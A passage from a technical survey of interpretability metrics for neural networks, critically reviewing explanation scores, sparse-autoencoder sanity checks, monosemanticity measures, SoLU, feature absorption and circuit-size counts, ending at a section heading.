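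The score is not wrong about a feature for "small", which may well be monosemantic. The mistake would be to take the feature as evidence of something the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that a different measure separates the two kinds of network better. It is the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where *pₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest passages. A feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, average entropy rises in later layers, but in random ones it doesn't. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained network had features with both high entropy and a high explanation score. Those features are better candidates for learned concepts, although entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract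 a feature is.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and made parts of the SAE random instead. Each SAE feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activations. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE and judged whether each feature was active in 100 passages, half of which activated it.

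In their best-known comparison, Korznikov and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for a partly random one. Each decoder direction in the second SAE started out random, and training had to keep its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or more. They conclude that a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves much room for learning. If a concept direction *c* is perpendicular to a random starting direction *s*, the direction 0.8*s* + 0.6*c* satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. More importantly, an explanation score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder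 was free to learn as usual.

A stricter version fixes the encoder weights at random values and trains only the activation threshold and the decoder. About 30 percent of these features scored above 0.7. In the ordinary SAE, at least two thirds must have scored above 0.7, since the average was 0.90 and no score exceeds 1. Learned features therefore do score higher than random ones on average. But a score of 0.7 for a single feature is poor evidence that it was learned, because nearly a third of random features score higher.

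The ordinary SAEs usually did significantly better on other common measures. For example, when Korznikov and colleagues used a single feature to detect a concept such as a profession or a programming language, the ordinary SAE did so in 21 of 30 comparisons. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs.

### Repeating the test with other settings

A feature's score can also change because the researcher happened to draw different passages. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for SAE features from Pythia-160M and the larger model Apertus-8B. They varied one setting at a time and computed the intraclass correlation:

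ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features do not persist. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
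|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Paraphrasing a description hardly changes its simulation and detection scores, but it does change its fuzzing score, which suggests that fuzzing scores depend partly on wording rather than meaning. Drawing new passages almost eliminates the differences between features in simulation and detection scores. On these two tests, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped no more with the ten highest-scoring in another than two random lists would.

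A low ICC means that a single run can't reliably rank the features, either because scores vary widely between runs or because all the features are about equally easy to describe. Averaging over *m* draws raises an ICC of ρ to *m*ρ/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Detection on Pythia needs five draws to reach 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend, and 14 to reach 0.75. For simulation, the ICC is so close to zero that averaging is unlikely to help.

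Van der Ben and colleagues also argue that these settings make comparisons between SAEs unreliable. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. This is less of a problem if both SAEs go through the same pipeline, because averaging over hundreds of features reduces the noise in individual scores. The choice of text is a more serious problem because it can shift the whole average, which makes it risky to compare scores from papers that used different text. Pythia's average simulation score varied by 0.14 across four collections of text, far more than the gap of 0.03 between the two Gemma SAEs.

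Chen points out that this kind of check misses any cue that is present under every setting, such as the number of marks. Such a cue adds no variance, so scores can be perfectly stable even when they depend little on the description.

The choice of text can also change what a neuron seems to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found patterns in the language model BERT that looked consistent but were illusory. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the text, because common datasets cover only a small part of the range of possible sentences. For instance, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would look like a cat neuron in articles about pets and a car neuron in motoring magazines.

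Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. A good description can still score lower on new text, because some features may be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code. But such specialization is unlikely to explain the poor agreement that van der Ben and colleagues found between two general collections of web text.

### Broad descriptions and weak activations

A good score should fall when the description gets worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by altering the set of inputs that fit a correct description. They either randomly removed half of them, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added wrong ones, to imitate one that is too broad. Only five of 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall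 curve. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most strongly, as Bills and colleagues did.

A metric can give a bad description a high score when the concept is rare. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and one description fits exactly those 100. A broader description also fits 100 inactive passages, so half of the passages it fits don't activate the feature. But it still fits every active passage, and it wrongly fits only 100 of the 9,900 inactive ones, or about 1%.

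| Metric | Correct description | Description that is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Fuzzing and detection results usually come as balanced accuracy or similar measures, which is another reason to include inactive passages that almost fit.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a crowdsourced study of 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, measuring the correlation between descriptions and activations across all images. The best description method had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that rely on large language models scored about 0.12, possibly because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and so produce descriptions that are too specific. A correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in activation. The raters were wrong about 13 percent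 of the time, which probably lowered these figures. Oikarinen and colleagues expect strong activations to be a better guide to SAE features than to neurons.

Yes-or-no tests also ignore how active a feature is. Zhang and Wang give a language model the description and three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. To check the test, they created 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct description and one that reversed high and medium activation. Their test gave the correct description a higher score for all 80 features, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

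Zhang and Wang then applied the test to features from more than 600 SAEs. The language model found the right order 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1 percent for the rest. They interpret this difference as hidden polysemanticity, meaning that an SAE can have a good average score while its most prominent features mix several concepts.

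The difference is small, and about a third of the SAEs don't show it. It is larger for BatchTopK SAEs, a common type, at 61.5 percent for the most prominent quarter and 69.9 percent for the least prominent. A wrong order could also mean that a feature represents one concept that is hard to put into words. Better evidence for polysemanticity comes from 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, in which the prominent features were less likely to be active for only one concept.

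### Checking what a feature does

All these scores test whether a description matches when a neuron or feature is active, but a description can be right about that and wrong about the neuron or feature's effect. Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of descriptions for GPT-2 XL neurons, and also tested causation. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron passes the concept on to later layers, then intervened on the neuron to see whether the output changed accordingly. They found little or no support for this causal claim, even for the highest-scoring descriptions. The neurons may still be relevant, because each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of them and others may carry the same information.

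Two features can also have different descriptions but nearly the same effect on the model's output. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Across prompts, the two directions changed the output in almost the same way. A test based on activations, or a reader relying on the descriptions, would count two concepts, even though later layers receive roughly the same signal from both features.

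### What to report with a score

Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about a description only if

score with the real description > best score without a description ≥ score with a shuffled description

where all three scores use the same passages and the middle one is the best that any simple rule achieves from the way the passages were built. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs fail, because 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's simulation scores on the new passages pass, since the best single position to predict for all features scores only 0.015.

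Passing is a minimum requirement. Depending on what researchers want to conclude, the other studies suggest further comparisons:

| Conclusion | Comparison to report |
|---|---|
| The model learned this feature | The same test on a network with random weights, along with the entropy across tokens |
| This feature is easier to describe than that one | Scores averaged over at least five draws of passages, with the ICC |
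| This SAE is more interpretable than that one | Both SAEs tested with the same text, explainer and scorer, with separate results for the most prominent features |
| The feature represents this concept and no other | Precision as well as recall, on a second collection of text |
| The model uses the feature for this concept | The change in the output after an intervention on the feature |

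## Scoring and training for monosemantic neurons

A bad description can lower a neuron's explanation score, so some researchers use scores that need no description. Most of these scores measure how similar a neuron's activating inputs are to one another, assuming that a neuron with one meaning should respond to similar things. Others use class labels or the activations alone, and a few are simple enough to add to a training loss.

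### Finding the odd one out

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a test called intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five 32-token passages and tries to pick the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. In each trial, the four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The score averages over all ten tenths, so it covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

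Paulo and Belrose did the intruder detection task themselves for 56 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent on the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Explanation scores correlated less with the human results, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This comparison favours intruder detection, because Claude was doing the same task as the humans, and the humans had designed it. The test also needs a capable model, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 percent of the time.

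A polysemantic feature can still do well on this test. The active passages have marks on the tokens that activate the feature, while the intruder has marks on random tokens. For a feature that responds to cats and cars, the marked words might be "cat", "car", "car", "cat" and "of". A reader can pick out "of" without finding anything in common between cats and cars. Chen found a similar weakness in fuzzing. Marking a meaningful word in the intruder would make the test harder.

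In a second experiment, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature only registered whether one concept was present, strong and weak activations should look alike, and accuracy should be about 20 percent. When one passage came from the weakest tenth and the other four from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. When it had to find a strong activation among weak ones, its accuracy could be as low as 13 percent, perhaps because the strong passage looked like the most typical of the five. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off. Some may represent a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is, while others may have additional meanings at weak activations.

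### Comparing the images that activate a neuron

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score for vision models. It relies on a separate network, the image encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity *sₙₘ* of two images is the cosine between their embeddings. The neuron's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *ãₙ* is the rescaled activation on image *n*. The score is then

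MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. A pair counts for a lot only if both images activate the neuron strongly. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but no neuron could then reach the scores of 1.00 that it reports.)

As an example, take two neurons and four images:

| | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Ruler | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
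| Neuron A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the encoder gives the two parrots a similarity of 0.8 and every other pair 0.1. For neuron A, only the pair of parrots has any weight, so the score is 0.8. For neuron B, the score is (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or about 0.28.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against the judgement of 71 crowd workers. For each of 1,000 pairs of neurons, three workers saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each neuron and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the neuron with the higher score in 79 percent of pairs. This figure was 56 percent when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. The study supports the score as a measure of how similar a neuron's most strongly activating images look to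 people, but the workers did not judge images that activated the neurons more weakly.

The score depends heavily on the encoder. The ordinary neurons of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, average 0.01 when the encoder is DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is a smaller version of CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, explain that this happens because some encoders give almost any two images similar embeddings. The average similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3. If the encoder in the example gave the parrots a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair 0.5, neuron B would score 0.60, even though it still responds to both parrots and rulers. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same encoder.

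The low score of ordinary neurons may also have little to do with their meanings. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the scores of CLIP's neurons in a typical layer have a standard deviation of only 0.0003. These neurons' activations are non-zero on nearly every image, and rescaling probably gives most images a middling weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron responds to. SAE features avoid this problem because they are zero on most images. Scoring both neurons and features on only their top 1 percent of images would be fairer.

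Rare features cause the opposite problem. In the widest SAEs, which have 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer tested, and the worst scored between −0.10 and −0.14. The average similarity of *k* equally weighted images cannot be lower than −1/(*k* − 1), so a score of −0.14 means no more than about eight images carry most of the weight. A score of 1.00 could also come from just two nearly identical photographs. The averages are more informative, at 0.01 for CLIP's neurons and between 0.03 and 0.23 for SAE features. But crowd workers agreed with the score only 56 to 71 percent of the time when scores differed by so little.

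Allowing fewer active features per image raises the score but makes the reconstruction worse. In one comparison, SAEs with 50 active features had an average score of 0.07 and explained 75 percent of the variance in the model's activations. With one active feature, the average score rose to 0.37, but the explained variance fell to 31 percent. The features looked clearer because the SAE left out most of what the model represents, so the score means little without the reconstruction error.

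Pach and colleagues also showed that some features affect what a model writes. When they forced a "pencil" feature to be highly active in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, its love poem turned into a poem about pencils. Their numerical results average over many features, so they don't show whether higher-scoring features have clearer effects.

### Counting the features that two images share

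Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky score does without an encoder. It is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two things in terms of the features they share and the features only one of them has. If *A* and *B* are the sets of SAE features active on two images, their similarity is

T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

where *A* \ *B* contains the features active only on the first image. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which gives the number of shared features divided by the number active on either image. A feature counts as active if its activation is above its average in the training data. Its Tversky score is the average of *T* over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active.

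Suppose a "wings" feature is active on three images:

| Image | Active features |
|---|---|
| Flying bird | wings, beak, feathers, sky |
| Perched bird | wings, beak, feathers, branch |
| Aeroplane | wings, engine, runway, sky |

The two birds share three of five features, for a similarity of 0.6. The flying bird and the aeroplane have a similarity of 2/6, and the perched bird and the aeroplane 1/7. A feature active on all three images would score 0.36, the average of the three similarities, while a feature active only on the two birds would score 0.6. The score is therefore higher for concepts that always appear in the same surroundings than for broader concepts that are just as clear.

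Duplicate features raise the score. If the SAE had ten copies of the "wings" feature, each copy would score 0.74 instead of 0.36. Filus and Pokuciński warn about meaningless features that are active together, and suggest also checking how much the embeddings of the activating images vary. That check would catch the duplicates, but it makes the method depend on embeddings again.

The score also depends on how many features can be active per image. Two images that activate the same feature have at least that feature in common, so *T* is at least 1/19 (about 0.05) if at most ten features can be active, but it can fall to 1/127 (about 0.008) if the limit is 64. This probably contributes to the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found for SAEs with ten active features.

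They did not compare the score with human judgement. Instead, they compared it with the MonoSemanticity score, using three vision models and 18 SAEs for each. Correlations across features ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. They also used the SAE features to sort images into 100 classes and then deleted the feature that mattered most for a class. The accuracy lost on that class had a correlation with an SAE's average score of:

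| Vision model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The Tversky score does better only for CLIP, where the encoder problem is worst. Both sets of correlations may partly reflect the number of active features, since an SAE that uses ten features per image has fewer others to compensate when one is missing.

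### Raising and lowering class selectivity

In image classifiers, researchers have long used class labels to judge how specialized a neuron is. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, define class selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. (They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The index is 0 if all classes activate the neuron equally and 1 if only one class activates it. They chose it because it resembles other common measures and is easy to compute and to use in training, not because it agrees with human judgement.

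The index is a poor measure of monosemanticity because it depends on which classes are labeled in the dataset. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a neuron with an average activation of 6 on cats and cars and 0 on the other eight has a μ_rest of 0.67 and a selectivity of 0.80. A neuron that detects fur, with an average of 6 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 on the other six, scores only 0.50, although it responds to a single concept. With 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, the cat and car neuron would score 0.99.

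Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need selective neurons. Earlier studies had ablated selective neurons in trained networks, with conflicting results. Ablation can't show whether a network could have learned to do without selective neurons, so they added selectivity to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A positive α raises selectivity and a negative α lowers it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by more than half without reducing accuracy, and removing nearly all of it reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at every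 strength tested, and the strongest setting brought it down to about 25 percent.

A network could lower the index without becoming less selective in any useful sense. Adding 10 to the cat and car neuron's activation on every image reduces its selectivity from 0.80 to 0.20, but the next layer can subtract the 10 again. A network could also spread the same information over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for both possibilities by comparing networks' activations with a measure that ignores such shifts and mixtures. Networks trained against selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the training had done more than rearrange the same information. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective combinations of neurons. Training against selectivity made these less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where much of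 the selectivity may only have moved from individual neurons to combinations.

These results are good evidence that image classifiers do not need selective neurons to be accurate. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure whether networks with low selectivity are harder to understand. More recent work, including Saha and colleagues' ablation experiments, also supports Leavitt and Morcos's warning against relying on single neurons.

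### Softmax linear units

While Gao and colleagues limit the number of non-zero weights, an earlier project at Anthropic tried to make activations sparser. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns it into positive numbers that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the larger inputs. The layer multiplies each neuron's input by its share. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strongly active neurons suppress the weaker ones. A concept that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should encourage the network to give each concept its own neuron.

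On its own, the change made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following the activation function with layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones of about the same size.

To test whether the neurons were easier to interpret, some of the authors looked at 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary models, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. With 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 percent,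 a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the normalization but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU accounted for only part of the improvement.

The normalization that restored performance also lets the network undo the suppression. Suppose a concept is spread over two of four neurons, with inputs (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). SoLU reduces this to about (0.026, 0.026, 0, 0), which looks like almost nothing. But after normalization it becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), exactly as it would have without SoLU. This works when no neuron in the layer is strongly active, since the normalization otherwise rescales everything by the size of the large activations. More generally, all the shares in a softmax have the same denominator, and normalization cancels it:

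LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The denominator therefore changes the activations the raters saw but not what later layers receive. This is similar to rescaling neurons to improve an n-cut.

Elhage and colleagues looked for signs that the network was still using concepts spread over many neurons, at activations too small for the raters to notice. They examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly in descriptions of body parts, and one of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, far more examples were unrelated to it after normalization than before. They examined only one neuron this way, and the person sorting the examples knew which came from before normalization and which from after. But together with the drop in performance without normalization, the result makes it plausible that the network was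 still using concepts in this way.

In a later note, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". Further experiments had made them doubt that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations usually has one meaning overall, at least once someone optimizes for clear strong activations. There is good evidence that SoLU gives smaller models more neurons that look interpretable at a glance, but not that it makes the whole network more interpretable.

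### Training against monosemanticity

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, try to make language models less monosemantic. Larger models seem to have fewer monosemantic neurons, so they reason that suppressing these neurons in smaller models might improve performance. They also use a "Monosemanticity Score", but it has nothing to do with the one for images. For an activation *z*,

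φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

where *z̄* is the neuron's average activation and *S*² is its variance. This measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, φ is 99 whenever the neuron is active. The value is the same whether all of those inputs are about cats or half of them are about cars. And because the formula divides by the variance, the average of φ over all inputs is about 1 for every neuron.

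Wang and colleagues acknowledge that φ, a score from earlier work, "lacks experimental validation", so they test it. They use labelled text, such as code in different programming languages, to find the ten neurons in each model whose activations best identify a single label. On text with that label, these neurons had much higher φ than on other text, and higher φ than randomly chosen neurons had on their own best label. The test is weak because it picks neurons whose activation changes sharply with a label, and φ measures sharp changes in activation. It also can't detect any unlabelled meanings a neuron may have.

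They then trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps. In two middle layers, they penalized log (z − z̄)² for the 2 percent of neurons with the highest φ. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks rose by about 2 percent of its original value. For the largest model, tested without worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

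| Benchmark | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| PIQA | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| SciQ | 79.1% | 81.5% |

The gain on ARC-Challenge amounts to about six more correct answers out of about 1,200. Wang and colleagues' main table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In the 410-million-parameter model, when the prompt had no examples, randomly silencing 20 percent of neurons during training worked as well as the penalty.

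Better benchmark results would not show that the neurons became less monosemantic either. The penalty leaves out the variance, so a network can reduce the penalty by rescaling neurons, which leaves φ unchanged. Like Leavitt and Morcos' results, the gains suggest that accuracy doesn't depend on highly selective neurons, but neither study's score distinguishes a neuron with one meaning from a neuron with several.

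### Features with hidden exceptions

SAE training doesn't optimize any of these scores, but its sparsity penalty is meant to encourage monosemantic features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows how a network can satisfy this penalty with features that only look monosemantic. The problem arises when one concept always comes with another. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S.

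Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", its activation is the sum of the two. If an SAE has one feature for each concept, both features activate at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. But the SAE can point its "short" feature halfway between the two directions. That feature alone, at a strength of √2, reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short" but works normally on other words. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Keeping the decoder's weight vectors at a fixed length does not prevent it.

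They showed this with an SAE trained on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first feature activated only when the second concept was absent, and the second feature's direction included both concepts.

The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A different feature, active on variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has about a fifth of the other feature's similarity to the direction for "starts with S", but it is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much along that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's ability to identify the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the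 feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had much effect. This is good causal evidence that the "short" feature carries the information that the word starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem. First-letter features in very sparse SAEs tended to be rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those in less sparse SAEs had the opposite problem. The 2025 benchmark SAEBench has since included a test for absorption.

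Most scores that don't use descriptions cannot detect these exceptions. Intruder detection, the MonoSemanticity score and the Tversky score all rate a feature by the inputs on which it is active, so they don't penalize it for the inputs it misses. An explanation score could detect the exceptions if its inactive passages included words like "short", but random passages rarely do. The exceptions matter most when someone uses a feature as a detector. A feature for deceptive text could look clear and still fail to activate on one kind of deception.

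### Training on an explanation score

None of these studies trained a network on an explanation score. Bills and colleagues optimized one when they searched GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to describe, but they did not change the network's weights. The effects of training on such a score therefore still have to be inferred.

A network could probably raise its score without becoming easier to understand. Features that respond to a single word are easy to describe, and Heap and colleagues found them even in networks with random weights, so training might favour them over more abstract features. A network could also encode other concepts in very weak activations, as SoLU networks seem to have done, and a test that treats those activations as inactive would miss them. Researchers could check for both problems by keeping only the activations that the descriptions predict and measuring what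 share of the model's behaviour remains. If the score rose during training but this share did not, training would have improved the score without making the network easier to understand.

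## Finding the smallest circuit and counting it

Unlike scores for single neurons and features, circuit size accounts for the connections between them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have developed its use the furthest. They trained transformers with very few non-zero weights, then checked whether these models solve simple tasks with smaller circuits than ordinary models do.

### Training with few weights

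The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually keep fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

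Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in that shared list). This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels or use more neurons for it than necessary.

Circuit size is used here only to measure success, but it is closely linked to the training target, weight sparsity. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that weight sparsity "naturally implies circuit sparsity" if one treats the model's neurons and channels as its features. The researchers also considered interpretability when they chose between designs, which is a mild form of optimizing a score by selection. For example, they found a bug in the schedule for removing weights but kept it because fixing it seemed to slightly worsen both capability and interpretability.

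### From a task to a number

In one of the 20 two-way Python tasks, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel at the point where a layer reads from or writes to it. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The simplest circuit in a multilayer perceptron has one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, which makes three nodes and two edges.

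To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues freeze the model and train a mask with one number per node. If the number is positive, the node stays. If not, they replace its activation with its average over the training text. The mask is the same for every prompt and every token. Training minimizes

task loss + *c* · *k*

where *k* is the number of nodes that stay and *c* sets how much each node costs. A keep-or-remove switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place.

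They then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15. At this loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the circuit gives the correct continuation is about 86 percent, since *e*^−0.15 ≈ 0.86. Guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs, because removing so many nodes often leaves its probabilities badly calibrated.

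Finally, they count the edges between the remaining nodes and take the geometric mean of the counts across tasks. For circuits with 9, 90 and 900 edges, the geometric mean is 90, while the ordinary average is 333. Halving the edge count of any one circuit lowers the geometric mean by the same amount, so the largest circuits don't dominate it.

The result is the smallest circuit found, and a better search might find a smaller one. For each model and task, Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times with different settings, and the results usually improved a lot towards the end. Learning masks produced much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. Comparing two models therefore requires an equally thorough search in both.

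### Counting the string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in an early layer process the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, so it detects the mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.

Second, an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. In attention, each token has a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they copy from it. A token's query determines which keys it responds to. Here the detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so that token attends to the opening mark, which has a high key. Copying the value from there makes the matching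 mark the most likely continuation.

The totals fit the following breakdown:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading out |
|---|---|---|
| Channels the neurons read from | 2 | 4 (each channel to both neurons) |
| Neurons | 2 | 2 (each neuron to one channel) |
| Channels the neurons write to | 2 | 0 |
| Channels the attention head reads from | 2 | 2 (one to the key, one to the value) |
| Query, key and value | 3 | 1 (from the value) |
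| Channel the attention head writes to | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Each of the two channels that carry the neurons' results counts as two nodes, one where the neurons write to it and one where the attention head reads from it. No weight connects these two nodes, so the second node adds no edge. The query also adds a node but no edge, because it is constant.

### Connections outside the circuit

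A circuit's size doesn't show how closely its parts are tied to the rest of the network. The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value in the string-closing circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Even the total is small compared with the 4,096 edges of a single neuron in a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the usual width in these experiments. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit by following its edges, without knowing the task in advance.

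In the bracket-counting circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, which measures how deeply the list is nested. A second head checks whether this measure is high enough to require two closing brackets. In simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the string-closing circuit, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the description, and these have another 1,217 edges. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

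The simplified bracket circuit would seem the easier of the two to understand if judged only by size. The number of outside connections is better evidence of whether a circuit is a separate module, because each edge the circuit doesn't use is a way for its parts to take part in something else. Gao and colleagues report this number only for the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they chose for looking simple.

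### How much smaller the circuits are

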